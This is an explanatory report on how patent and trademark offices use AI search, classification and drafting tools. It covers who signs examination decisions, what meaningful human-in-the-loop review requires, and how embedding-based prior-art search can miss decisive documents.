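# Human Control and Responsibility When Patent and Trademark Offices Examine Applications with AI

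## How an application is examined and who signs the decision

Patent and trademark offices are public bodies that decide whether an applicant gets exclusive rights over an invention or a brand. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years from filing. A trademark registration protects a name, logo or other sign that customers use to recognise whose goods they are buying. Examiners at these offices check very large numbers of applications against the law. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) received about 527,000 new patent applications in fiscal year 2024 and had 8,944 patent examiners at the end of that year, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges*, a 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress.

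Patent and trademark offices have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for earlier inventions and similar marks, sort and summarise applications, and in some cases draft parts of examiners' letters. They say a human examiner still makes the final decision to grant a patent, register a mark or refuse an application. How meaningful that assurance is depends on what examiners do at each step and who signs the decision.

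*USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), an audit by the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, uses the US statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. A classifier is a program that assigns an item, such as a patent application, to one or more categories from a fixed list, such as technical classes. A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next words, which lets it produce new text such as a summary or a draft letter. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that works through a task in several steps and chooses its own searches or other actions.

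### A patent application from filing to grant

In a hypothetical case, a small company designs an ice cream maker and files a patent application at the USPTO. The specification describes the machine and how to build it, with drawings. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the company wants to protect. Claim 1 might cover an ice cream maker with a rotating drum, a cooling liquid sealed in the drum's wall, and a scraper that reverses direction when the mixture stiffens. A rival infringes that claim only if its machine has all of those features. Each feature the company adds therefore narrows the claim, but also makes the examiner more likely to allow it.

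Staff first check that the application is complete, and a contractor then classifies it by technology. The classification scheme is a tree, which the Inspector General's audit illustrates with a branch that happens to fit this machine: section A covers human necessities, A23 the treatment of foods, and A23G 9/086 making ice cream in batches in a rotating container with a cooling medium. A single application can carry dozens of codes. They help route it to an examiner with the right technical background, and they group earlier documents so that examiners can find them.

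The USPTO has nine technology centers, each divided into small specialist groups called art units. A supervisor in the art unit assigns each application to an examiner. USPTO officials told GAO that supervisors base these assignments on each examiner's workload, not on the complexity of the application or the examiner's skills.

The examiner works out what the claims cover and then searches for prior art, which is anything publicly known before the application, including patents and published applications from any country, journal articles, books and websites. A 1998 appliance catalogue picturing a similar drum would count. USPTO's *Examiner's Letter or Action*, a chapter of the manual that US patent examiners follow, includes the federal rule on examination, which calls for "a thorough investigation of the available prior art".

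Two legal tests depend on what the search finds, and a document that nobody found can't affect the result of either. The first is novelty. If the 1998 catalogue shows a machine with the drum, the sealed liquid and the reversing scraper, claim 1 fails because it is not new. The second is obviousness, which asks whether a person with ordinary skill in the field would have found the invention obvious in light of what already existed. If one old patent shows the chilled drum and another shows a dough mixer whose paddle reverses when the dough thickens, the examiner may conclude that any competent appliance engineer would have combined the two. Testing for novelty is fairly close to matching the claim against a document. Obviousness takes more judgement, and two careful examiners with the same documents may well disagree about it.

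The examiner also checks that the claims cover something that can be patented, unlike a law of nature or an abstract idea, and that the application describes the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to make and use it.

The examiner records the outcome in an office action, a written communication of objections, rejections and reasons. Under the USPTO's rules, the examiner must cite the best references available, identify the relevant part of a complex document and explain why it matters. In the invented case, the examiner's first office action rejects claim 1 as obvious over the drum patent and the dough mixer patent, but states that claim 4, which puts a temperature sensor in the scraper blade, would be allowable if the company rewrote it as a standalone claim. According to the USPTO's *Understanding the Patent Examination Process* (2020), anyone can read the office actions once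 the office has published the application, and they serve as a legal record in later court cases.

The company can now argue that the examiner is wrong or amend its claims. If it adds the sensor to claim 1 and the examiner finds nothing closer, the examiner allows the application, the company pays a fee and the USPTO issues the patent. If it argues and the examiner is not persuaded, the next office action is usually a "final rejection". Despite the name, the applicant may still pay for continued examination or appeal, according to People's Law Library, a legal information website.

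An examiner must give the applicant reasons for every rejection, but the rule for allowances is weaker. If the file does not already make the reasons for an allowance clear, the examiner may record them but does not have to. A patent can therefore issue with little on record about why the examiner allowed the application.

### A trademark application with a logo

The same company wants to register its logo, a polar bear turning a crank above the words "Bruin Churn", for ice cream makers. The application lists the goods, which fall into numbered classes. A trademark examiner, whom the USPTO calls an examining attorney, then searches the federal database for registered and pending marks that might conflict.

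The most common reason for refusal is likelihood of confusion, which means the marks are so similar, and the goods so related, that customers would probably think they come from the same source. USPTO's *Likelihood of confusion* gives the example of "T. Markey" and "Tee Marquee", which conflict because people could pronounce them the same way. Logos can conflict because they share a dominant picture, even if only one includes words. If another firm has already registered the cranking bear, without words, for kitchen mixers, the examining attorney has good grounds to refuse Bruin Churn. If the other firm's application is still pending, the examining attorney warns the company that a refusal may follow once that mark registers.

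Similarity to an earlier mark is not enough on its own for a refusal. Dove soap and Dove ice cream bars, for example, have different owners, and both marks are registered. Examining attorneys weigh a list of considerations known as the DuPont factors, and USPTO papers from one appeal show arguments over six of them. A refusal can also cover only part of an application. According to USPTO papers in a case filed in May 2021, the examining attorney refused registration for goods in two drinks classes but not for the applicant's services in a third class. The refusal was based on an earlier mark, NEW BASIN DISTILLING COMPANY, registered for liquor.

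If the examining attorney finds no obstacle, or the applicant overcomes the objections, the USPTO publishes the mark so that others can oppose it. If the mark is already in use and no opposition succeeds, the USPTO registers it.

### Who decides

At the USPTO, primary examiners have earned the authority to sign decisions on patent applications. Junior examiners carry out the same steps, but a primary examiner must review and approve their work before it goes out. USPTO's *Actions Which Require the Attention of a Primary Examiner* lists 24 kinds of action for which the primary examiner is to be "personally responsible", including allowances, final rejections and answers on appeal.

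When an assistant examiner is new, the review begins with a conversation in which the assistant explains the invention and discusses the references that seem most pertinent. The primary examiner may indicate what action to take and how to apply those references. The assistant then initials the office action and the primary examiner signs it. Long before AI tools arrived, patent offices were used to one person signing what another had prepared. The signer relies on someone else's search and reasoning, but has a duty to review the work so that the signature reflects the signer's own judgement. Primary examiners sign their own work without a second signature, although supervisors check a sample of it and a separate quality office reviews a subset of decisions afterwards.

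The examining attorney decides whether to refuse a US trademark application. Here too, some staff lack signing authority. Under an older edition of the USPTO trademark manual, a supervisory attorney indicates the action in their cases.

At the European Patent Office (EPO), a group of examiners called an examining division decides each patent application. *General and institutional provisions*, the opening part of the European Patent Convention, the treaty under which the EPO examines applications, requires three technically qualified examiners, with a legally qualified fourth where the case needs one. If the votes tie, the chair's vote decides. But according to the 2025 edition of the EPO's *Guidelines for Procedural Aspects of Substantive Examination*, one examiner, the "first member", normally carries out all the substantive examination and writes to the applicant in the division's name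 until the case is ready for grant, refusal or a summons to a hearing.

The other two members then each consider the case individually and give an opinion, according to an earlier edition of the guidelines reproduced in xepc.eu's *Tasks of the other members of the examining division*. If both agree with the first member's recommendation, they need not consult further. Otherwise, the three discuss the case and try to reach a unanimous view. All three then sign the written decision, even if one disagreed. The EPO guidelines allow a colleague to sign for an absent member only in exceptional cases. A seal may replace the signature.

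EPO appeal boards have treated the make-up of the division as affecting whether its decision is valid. In case T 714/92, an examiner had left the division before the date of the decision, and nothing in the public file showed that this examiner had agreed to the text. The board declared the decision void from the start, according to xepc.eu's *Examining division*, a copy of the EPO's case law digest. The board wanted evidence that each named member had agreed to the decision.

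India assigns the search and the decision to different people. Under the Patents Act, as published in the government's India Code collection, an Examiner investigates whether earlier publications anticipate the invention and reports to the Controller. If the report is adverse, the Controller (or an officer exercising the Controller's functions) sends the applicant the gist of the objections, hears the applicant on request, and may refuse the application or require changes.

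### Appeals and the two kinds of error

A refused applicant can appeal in each of these systems. In the United States, patent applicants appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board and trademark applicants to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, both inside the USPTO, and from there to the federal courts. EPO applicants appeal to the boards of appeal, where they can contest the procedure as well as the result. In *T 1207/09* (2014), an appeal against a refusal for lack of novelty, one issue was that the EPO had replaced one of the three examiners before the hearing without telling the applicant. In India, applicants appeal to the High Court, normally within three months.

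These routes exist to correct wrong refusals. A wrong refusal harms the applicant, who loses protection it should have had or settles for narrower claims than it deserves, often after publication has shown rivals how the invention works. The applicant also knows about the refusal, has the reasons in writing and has a motive to contest it.

When an office wrongly grants a patent, businesses may pay to use technology that nobody should own, or spend heavily on a lawsuit to avoid paying, and customers may face higher prices. A wrong trademark registration can deprive a competitor of a name or confuse shoppers about who made what. In USPTO data for fiscal year 2023, 84 percent of patents met all four legal requirements, so about one in six failed at least one. A study cited by GAO found that courts held about 40 percent of litigated patents invalid, but this is weaker evidence about patents in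 general, because companies tend to license strong patents and go to court over weak ones. Under India's statute, examination does not guarantee a patent's validity, and the government and its officers are not liable for the examination.

Competitors are not parties to a patent examination at the USPTO or the EPO, so normally nobody argues against the grant. In India, by contrast, any person may oppose a published application before grant and ask for a hearing. Elsewhere, challenges mostly come after grant. In the United States they go to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board or a court, and at the EPO they go to an opposition division. xepc.eu's *Technically qualified examiners* notes that at least two of the division's three examiners must be new to the case. The challenger has to notice the patent, find the missing prior art and pay for the proceedings. A document that the search missed will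 usually go unmentioned at grant, because the examiner does not know it exists and the applicant has what it asked for.

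## What it means to keep a human in the loop

Patent and trademark offices usually describe the examiner's role when working with an AI tool as "human in the loop". Strictly, this means that a system's output takes effect only after a person has reviewed and adopted it. If the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, the human is *on* the loop. Under full automation, the system acts without anyone reviewing the individual case.

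An office could set up the same task in any of these ways. Suppose software reads the application for the ice cream maker and selects the code A23G 9/086. If a staff member must read the application and agree before the code goes on the file, a human is in the loop. If the software enters the code and sends the application straight to an art unit, where the examiner can send it back, a human is on the loop. If the software enters the code and nobody is assigned to check it, the task is fully automated.

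Legal scholars define a human in the loop differently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone involved in an individual decision made with an algorithm, even someone who approves everything unread. They chose this broad definition because laws often add a person to an algorithmic process without making sure that the person can do the job. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, count only people with some meaningful influence over particular cases, which would exclude an examiner who accepts every suggested code without checking it.

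Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues use the example of an elevator. Nobody is in the loop if the task is moving the car between floors, but a passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. In patent examination, a human is in the loop for the final decision because an examiner decides whether to allow the application. But when a search tool ranks millions of documents and puts 50 at the top, nobody reviews the ranking before it affects what the examiner reads. An office can truthfully report a human in the loop for the final decision while an earlier step runs automatically.

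### Ma's proposal for non-dispositive AI

In March 2022 Jerry Ma, the USPTO's Director of Emerging Technology, published a proposal for how governments should use AI. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he was the agency's responsible official for trustworthy AI. By his account, more than 8,000 of the roughly 12,800 officials who adjudicated cases in the US executive branch in 2017 worked at the USPTO, so the subject mattered beyond patents.

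Ma (2022) argues in *Toward a Non-Dispositive, Human-First Agenda for Public Sector AI* that governments should not use AI dispositively, meaning that its output should not settle a case unless a person has first exercised judgement. He calls a system that settles cases without that judgement "closed-loop". He proposes that agencies instead find out what their experts need to know and where their blind spots are, and build AI to help with those. AI may also take over clerical work that takes up experts' time, provided an expert reviews how the system did it and can step in.

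This rules out software that allows or rejects applications. Ma illustrates why with a test that US patent examiners apply to some inventions. The examiner asks whether the invention concerns an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon, and if so, whether it adds "significantly more". Courts are still working out what those words mean. Ma would not be astonished if a program trained on past decisions matched 90 percent of them, because certain words and flowcharts tend to appear in rejected applications. But the program would be detecting those words and flowcharts, not applying the test.

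He has three objections to letting such a program decide. First, it would not really be adjudicating, because nobody designed it to implement the law. Second, patent attorneys would soon discover which phrases get an application through and focus on them. Third, applicants would not learn what was wrong. In the ice cream case, the examiner told the company that claim 4 would be allowable if rewritten, which the company would not have learned from a bare "reject".

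The last objection is weaker than it was in early 2022 because language models can now write detailed legal reasons for a rejection, although fluent reasons may not match the process that produced the result. If anything, the worry about gaming has grown, since an applicant with a similar model could test draft claims against it before filing.

Ma puts search and classification on the permitted side. For classification, he argues that humans stay firmly in control because at least one examiner eventually sees every code and can correct it. Under the strict definition, though, this is a human on the loop, because the software's suggestion has already helped choose the examiner before that examiner sees it. Search raises a harder problem. If the ranked list omits the one document that would defeat a claim, and the examiner reads nothing else, the list has in effect settled whether the invention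 is new, even though no rule gives it that power. Whether a use is dispositive therefore depends partly on what the examiner does with the output.

### The argument that examiners remain in control

The USPTO still describes its tools much as Ma did. On 23 September 2026 its chief information officer, Deborah Stephens, said that the examiner leads and AI is "a supportive assistant", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. She said the agency had launched more than 20 AI tools, including one that had produced more than 100,000 summaries of patent applications for examiners within a few months.

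Written out in steps, the reasoning behind such statements is roughly this:

1. The tool's output is only advice.
2. An examiner reviews the output.
3. The examiner can detect its errors.
4. Therefore, the decision is the examiner's own.

One way to check whether an output is only advice is to see what happens if the examiner does nothing. A suggested code that takes effect unless somebody objects is more than advice. It also helps to know whether examiners can do the task without the tool and how often they change or ignore its output.

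A signature is poor evidence of review because it looks the same whether or not the signer read anything. Computer logs are better evidence because they can show whether an examiner opened the application behind a summary, how long it stayed open, and whether the examiner ran any other search. The figure of 100,000 summaries shows how much the tool is used, but not how many of those summaries anyone compared with the application.

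An office can test whether examiners detect errors by planting some. It could add a false citation to a draft, or remove a document it knows to be relevant from a search list, and count how many examiners notice. It would need both tests, because an examiner can look up a citation but can't as easily notice a missing document. Acceptance rates alone are weak evidence of whether examiners are checking the tool's work. If examiners accept 95 percent of suggested codes, the tool may be very good, or the examiners may have stopped looking, which psychologists call automation bias.

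Even if all of this is confirmed, the decision may not be the examiner's own. An examiner could read a draft and be able to spot a mistake in it, yet never form a view about whether the invention is obvious. Better evidence would be that the examiner can explain the decision to the applicant without the draft, or has written reasons that go beyond what the tool supplied. The law may treat the decision as the examiner's anyway, but that rule assigns responsibility and does little to show how the examiner reached the decision.

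### Five conditions for a real review

Crootof and colleagues think it may be fair to hold a person responsible for a decision made with an algorithm if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final call. European data protection authorities set a similar standard in guidance that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote. They want a reviewer with the "authority and competence to change the decision", and they do not accept a token gesture as human involvement. Examiners also have to give reasons for rejecting an application. Put together, these suggest five conditions:

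1. The examiner sees the material behind the output. For a summary, that is the application itself. For a search list, it is the documents on the list and some indication of what the tool did not search.
2. The examiner has the expertise to judge the output. Trained examiners start out with it, but people tend to lose skills that a machine now exercises for them, which engineers call "skill fade".
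3. The examiner has enough time. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan who studies government algorithms, has pointed out that human overseers often work to a tight schedule with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).
4. The examiner can depart from the output without penalty. The penalty may be small. If accepting a suggestion takes one click and changing it takes a written explanation, a busy examiner has a reason to accept.
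5. The examiner forms reasons and can record them. The examiner has to form them before deciding. Otherwise the explanation is a justification for something that has already happened.

These are matters of degree, and an examiner might meet them for one part of a decision and not for another.

### Three examiners who all sign

Suppose three qualified examiners each handle the ice cream maker application. The 1998 appliance catalogue shows a machine with every feature of claim 1 and the temperature sensor that claim 4 adds, so neither claim is new. The AI search tool ranks the catalogue very low because its scanned pages are mostly pictures.

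Examiner A searches before she reads the AI list. She works through the relevant technical codes and some old trade catalogues, finds the 1998 machine and rejects both claims. On the AI list, she then finds the dough mixer patent with the reversing paddle, which she had missed because it is filed under bakery equipment. Because she has already searched the field herself, she can also tell that the list is incomplete. She could easily have missed the catalogue too, but searching first gives her a second chance of finding it. This takes longer, so she can only work this way if the office allows time for it.

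Examiner B starts from the list and searches no further. He reads the top 20 documents carefully, finds the drum patent and the dough mixer patent, and rejects claim 1 as obvious. The rejection may be sound, since he has read both documents, understands the technology, and can explain why an engineer would have combined them. The company then moves the sensor from claim 4 into claim 1. Nothing on the list shows a sensor in a scraper blade, so B allows the claim, and the USPTO issues a patent for a machine that was on sale in 1998.

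B based his rejection on documents he had seen, but his allowance depended on there being no closer document, which the list could not show. The fourth condition helps him little here because, although he is free to disagree with the list, he doesn't know there is anything to disagree about. If his schedule leaves time for only one search, the office has more or less chosen this method for him.

Examiner C receives an office action drafted by a language model. The draft rejects claim 1 as obvious over the drum patent and the dough mixer patent, and states that claim 4 would be allowable. C opens both patents, confirms that the cited passages exist and that the draft describes them correctly, and adopts the draft. This check is useful because it would catch an invented citation or a misquoted passage. But it doesn't address the main legal question, which is whether an ordinary engineer working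 on ice cream machines would have thought of borrowing from a dough mixer. It also doesn't test the statement about claim 4, which has no citation to check.

C's position is a bit like that of a primary examiner who signs an assistant's work. But a primary examiner can ask the assistant where they searched and which references they rejected, while C, working from an AI draft, has to search and think about the claim personally. If the company's attorney calls to argue that nobody designing an ice cream maker would look at bakery equipment, and C can answer from C's own understanding, the reasons are C's even though a model drafted them.

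B and C could send the company identical office actions. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for arrangements in which a person appears to be involved but a machine has full control. That term would be too harsh for B and C, since both could have decided differently. But the company and its competitors see the same signature whether the examiner searched independently or stopped at item 20, so they cannot tell how much checking the examiner did.

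### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are often bad at the oversight such policies expect of them. The policies then make a poor tool look acceptable without fixing it, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. For example, a patent office that bought a weak search tool might answer every complaint by saying that examiners remain responsible for the search. If the tool missed a document and a bad patent issued, the office could blame the examiner.

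Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers assume that a person working with a machine will have the strengths of both. The pair may instead have new faults. Information can get lost between the screen and the person, or the machine can work too fast for the person to exercise judgement.

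Crootof and colleagues illustrate where the blame goes with the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. A notice on the ship's new navigation system showed which station controlled the steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs blame in this way and so protects the technology and the people who chose it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on the technical design of human-in-the-loop systems, also warns against "scapegoating" people for failures that are often outside their control.

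The criticism does not fully apply to patent offices, because a missed patent is less serious than a collision at sea and examiners have advantages that many overseers lack. Examiners are specialists who do the whole task themselves, whereas some of the people in these studies only approve or reject a machine's result. The criticism applies much better to B and C than to A, and would apply to more examiners if searching without the tool became a rare skill.

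Another reply is that examiners make mistakes without AI too. The one-in-six failure rate for US patents in fiscal year 2023 is only rough evidence of this, because some examiners already had AI search by then. *Automation Rights* (Lobel 2024) goes further, contrasting the urge to require a human in the loop with evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including health care and public administration. Even Crootof, Kaminski and Price disagree among themselves. Price has argued elsewhere that doctors make many mistakes and often will not improve on medical AI, while Crootof and Kaminski are more sceptical of AI.

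This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep AI away from examiners. If B finds more relevant documents with the list than B would have found alone, the list is an improvement, even though it missed the catalogue. The reply is weaker against Green, who objects that agencies count on human oversight without evidence that it works. Both points can be tested by comparing examiners who have the tool with similar examiners who don't, on cases where the right answer is already known.

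Human review can also be worth having when it works badly. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. Crootof and colleagues recount that an audit later found 93 percent of the accusations were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44 percent when a person reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure what the reviewers added. Still, few people would want to remove the reviewers given these figures, even though a 44 percent error rate is too high for their review to count as a working safeguard.

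An examiner can be valuable for reasons other than catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might play, such as correcting mistakes, giving reasons, being answerable, slowing the process down or just showing that somebody has done something. They want rule-makers to state which role the person is meant to play, because each needs different arrangements. An examiner who has to explain a rejection needs to understand what the tool did, while one who has to correct the tool's mistakes also needs the power to change the result and a fair chance of noticing when it is wrong.

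Green would put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works before adopting it. The public would then review and approve that case through a democratic process. That may be a lot to ask for every update to a search tool. US railroad rules, described by Crootof and colleagues, offer a more modest model. Designers of certain train control systems must allow for an operator's limited memory and attention, guard against too much reliance on the machine, and give the operator timely feedback about what the system did and why. For a patent search tool, an equivalent might be a notice above the results listing the collections the tool did not search and explaining how well it reads scanned pages, which would have given B a reason to look for old catalogues.

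## Searching for earlier inventions and similar marks with AI

An AI search tool calculated the ranked list that examiner B relied on. Older search tools match words or technical codes, so an examiner who types "scraper" misses a patent that calls the same part a "dasher". AI search compares documents using a measure of similarity learned from past examples, so it can find the dasher patent. The tool then ranks its results, and the examiner starts reading at the top.

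### From text to a ranked list

A program called an embedding model turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers that works like map coordinates. Djemmal, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation-Driven Multi-View Training for Patent Embeddings*, built one that produces 1,024 numbers per patent. They trained it largely on pairs of patents where an examiner had cited one while examining the other. Training moves the vectors of these linked patents closer together and those of unlinked patents further apart. Afterwards, documents on the same subject tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, even when their wording differs.

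An office can compute the vectors for its whole collection in advance. When a new application comes in, the model converts it into a vector, and the program compares that vector with each stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The program then lists the documents from highest score to lowest.

Two numbers per document are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first number stands for how much a text is about cooling and the second for how much it is about mixing (in a real model, the individual numbers have no such tidy meaning). The ice cream maker application has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Document A, a patent on a sorbet machine, has (0.6, 0.8). Document B, a long patent on refrigerated drums for factories, has (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so to get the cosine similarity of any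 two, the program multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results:

- application and document A: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96
- application and document B: (0.8 × 1) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.80

Document A therefore goes above document B.

The score of 0.96 doesn't mean that A contains 96 percent of the invention, or that claim 1 has a 96 percent chance of failing. Claim 1 requires a scraper that reverses, so if A's scraper turns only one way, the claim is still new over A, however much else the two machines share. The score also doesn't depend on dates, so a nearly identical machine could score close to 1 even if it became public too late to count as prior art.

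B might have one paragraph, deep in its description, about fitting the drum with sealed coolant and a scraper that reverses when the contents stiffen. That paragraph would be enough to defeat claim 1, but one paragraph on mixing among forty pages on refrigeration barely changes B's vector. Although an examiner with only two documents would read both, in a collection of millions a small difference in score can put thousands of other documents above B.

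The USPTO's notices about its search tools describe the inputs and training data but not the scoring formula, so this example shows the general method and may differ from what the USPTO uses.

### Why a decisive document can rank low

Length is one cause. Djemmal and colleagues cut off every text at 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each document in their collection began with the title, abstract and claims, so for many patents the vector would reflect little or nothing of the description. In a tool built this way, B's crucial paragraph would not affect its rank. The first AI feature in the USPTO's search system, however, compares the full text of patents, according to the agency's *New PE2E Search Tool Using AI Search Features* (2021).

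Obviousness causes a different difficulty, because a search that compares whole documents one at a time does not look for two patents that together cover a claim. The dough mixer patent matters to the ice cream application because of its reversing paddle, but almost everything else in it is about bread. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) measured a related effect by testing 22 embedding models on 113,148 patents for assistive technology. It counted a result as correct if one patent had cited the other. Every model did 55 to 65 percent worse when the cited patent belonged to a different category, for instance when a mobility patent cited a vision patent. Combining the models with ordinary word matching did not close the gap. Both authors work for Clarivate, which sells patent data and search services, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

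Drawings are another weak point for AI search. OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO*, a law firm's commentary, says the USPTO's main AI search tool uses only an application's text, and objects that drawings carry much of the information in mechanical cases. In May 2026 the USPTO asked vendors about an AI image search tool for patent examiners because text and classification searches alone were "no longer sufficient" for highly visual inventions, according to FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners* (2026).

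A search tool can rank only what is in its collection. The USPTO's main AI search returns patent documents, so the 1998 appliance catalogue would not appear in its results, and an examiner would have to look for it elsewhere.

### How much the rankings find

*Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 search programs on 1,000 US applications. Each program had to search about a million patents for the ones that USPTO examiners had cited in their first office actions. The best program placed 22.7 percent of them in its top 10 and 46.0 percent in its top 100, compared with 12.8 and 23.9 percent for a standard word-matching formula. Someone reading the same number of results would therefore find nearly twice as many of the examiners' references with learned similarity as with word matching, but the best list of 100 still left out more than half of them. The researchers had checked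 that every cited patent was in the collection, so the missing ones had been ranked too low.

Djemmal and colleagues, several of whom work for the patent search vendor Questel, report much better figures for their own model. It placed 58 percent of the documents bearing on novelty or inventive step (the European term for non-obviousness) in its top 10 results and 87 percent in its top 100. But their collection had only 75,050 documents. They also counted as correct answers later patents that cite the invention, even though no examiner could have used those patents against it.

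Neither team tested an office's own tool, and examiners search far larger collections than the teams used. By the end of 2021, the USPTO's search system included more than 69 million foreign patent documents. Both teams also treat examiners' citations as the right answers. This counts an equally good patent as a wrong answer if the examiner didn't cite it, and it can't reveal a document that both the program and the examiner missed.

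### The USPTO's search tools

The USPTO was automatically listing similar patents before it used AI. A system called PLUS picked keywords from an application, counted how often they appeared and looked for patents with a similar pattern, which could take hours. In October 2021 the agency released More Like This Document, according to USPTO's *New Artificial Intelligence Functionality in PE2E Search* (2022). The examiner chooses a patent found in an earlier search as an "anchor", and the tool lists others that resemble it, so the examiner has to find a good anchor before the tool can help. A small group of examiners had already tried an early version of the AI search on about 700 applications, alongside their normal searches.

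Similarity Search followed on 3 September 2022. It takes seconds and searches using the application's own description, claims, abstract and technical codes. The examiner can emphasise particular codes, paragraphs or single words. By 19 October 2022, about 4,600 people had used it on roughly 22,600 applications, according to the USPTO presentation *Artificial intelligence (AI)/IT updates* (Holcombe and Horner, 2022).

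The USPTO trains the models on patent texts, classifications, citations and people's ratings of how similar documents are. It leaves out the names of applicants, inventors and owners so that the models can't learn to favour or disfavour them. The models can still learn bias from citations, which reflect examiners' search habits. If past examiners of ice cream machines rarely looked at bakery patents, the models have few examples of a connection between the two fields.

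Similarity Search was optional for examiners at first. *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), a memo to all US patent examiners dated 24 October 2025, made it mandatory for plant applications and for utility applications, the ordinary kind that covers machines, chemicals and processes. Examiners must run the search and record it, but the memo doesn't require them to rely on the results or give up other kinds of search. The requirement makes the tool harder to evaluate, because there should no longer be a group of utility examiners working without it to compare with.

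### The EPO's search tools

According to the EPO's *Cutting-edge tools*, the office's main search tool is ANSERA, which works from concepts that the examiner specifies. The office has added an AI "pre-search", part of which suggests search terms. Slides from the EPO (2025) include an automatically generated group of words: "edge?, border?, edge-forming, border-forming". An examiner can read such a group and notice that it lacks "rim", but cannot check a list of 1,024 coordinates in that way.

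The pre-search also uses vectors. Kate (2024), in *How the European Patent Office uses AI to facilitate patent searches*, reported on a talk by Alexander Klenner-Bajaja of the EPO. The program shortlists the documents whose vectors are nearest to the application's, and examiners review the shortlist. The EPO counts the pre-search as a success if the shortlist includes at least one X document, which defeats novelty or inventive step by itself. The reported figure is around 60 percent for the top 80 documents, which seems to mean that about 60 percent of the shortlists contain an X document. That result is better if the count includes applications for which no X document exists.

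Another EPO model, SEARCHFORMER, was trained on claims paired with the passages that had destroyed their novelty, according to Yousefiramandi and Cooney. This is closer to the legal question than comparing whole documents, because a single passage can defeat a claim. It might give document B a better chance of being found. The EPO also plans to add a search for inventions disclosed mainly in drawings and to improve its handling of chemical structures, according to epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*.

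More than 40 national patent offices now use a search tool based on ANSERA, according to the EPO. The Global Legal Post's *UK IPO introduces patent search tool* reports that the UK's version ranks results by similarity and relevance. The tool gives smaller offices access to worldwide collections they would struggle to build alone. Companies often apply for patents on the same invention in several countries, and each office's search is another chance to find a document the others missed. But if the offices share a ranking method, a document that ranks low in one search may well rank low in the next.

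### What the examiner controls

Examiners decide what each document discloses, whether it defeats a claim and when to stop searching. They also influence the ranking by choosing the query. In the two-number example, suppose the examiner emphasises the paragraph about the refrigerated drum, which moves the application's vector to (0.96, 0.28). Document A now scores 0.80 and document B scores 0.96, so B ranks first. But the examiner needs some reason to suspect that refrigeration matters. Examiner A, who searched first, is more likely to have one than examiner B.

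After the examiner sets the query, the search tool's ranking determines which documents appear first, and an examiner who opens 30 of several hundred has judged only those 30.

Wang and colleagues measured where references drop out of such a process, using AI agents instead of a human reader. They gave the agents search tools and asked them to examine the same 1,000 applications. The agents saw titles and abstracts, chose which documents to open and then wrote an office action. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, retrieved 48.7 percent of the references that the human examiners had cited, opened 35.6 percent and used 32.4 percent. It therefore left more than a quarter of the cited references it had retrieved unopened. A trained examiner also has to choose from titles and abstracts, but may choose better.

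An AI agent can reach the correct decision on a patent application after an incomplete search. The agent whose decisions matched the examiners' most often, 87.6 percent of the time, used fewer than a fifth of the examiners' references. Most first office actions are rejections, so a program can often match the examiner's decision without finding the best documents. This matters to applicants because they have to amend their claims around the documents the office found, and a stronger document may surface years later in court.

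### Image search for designs and trademarks

Image search works similarly, but the program compares features of pictures instead of text. In July 2025 the USPTO announced DesignVision for examiners of design patents, which protect how a product looks. According to USPTO's *Design Vision* (2025), an examiner can upload up to seven images, give some visual features more weight than others and focus on part of a picture. One search covers designs and trademarks from more than 80 registers. These include the registers of the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers EU-wide trademarks and designs, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that runs international registration systems.

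Visual similarity is closer to the legal question for a design patent than for a trademark. According to Mondaq's *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation*, the USPTO has an image search that lets users upload a design and find visually similar federally registered marks. Given the Bruin Churn logo, it might well find the cranking bear registered for kitchen mixers. It could help most if the bear had been filed under the wrong design code, because an examining attorney searching by code would miss the mark.

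But visual similarity is only part of likelihood of confusion. A fishing tackle company's bear might look almost identical to the Bruin Churn bear and come first in the results, yet few people would expect that company to make ice cream machines. The plain words BREWIN CHURN, registered for ice cream makers, would be a far more serious problem because they sound the same as the applicant's name. An image search would probably miss them because they contain no picture. A search limited to registered marks would also miss a similar logo in a pending application.

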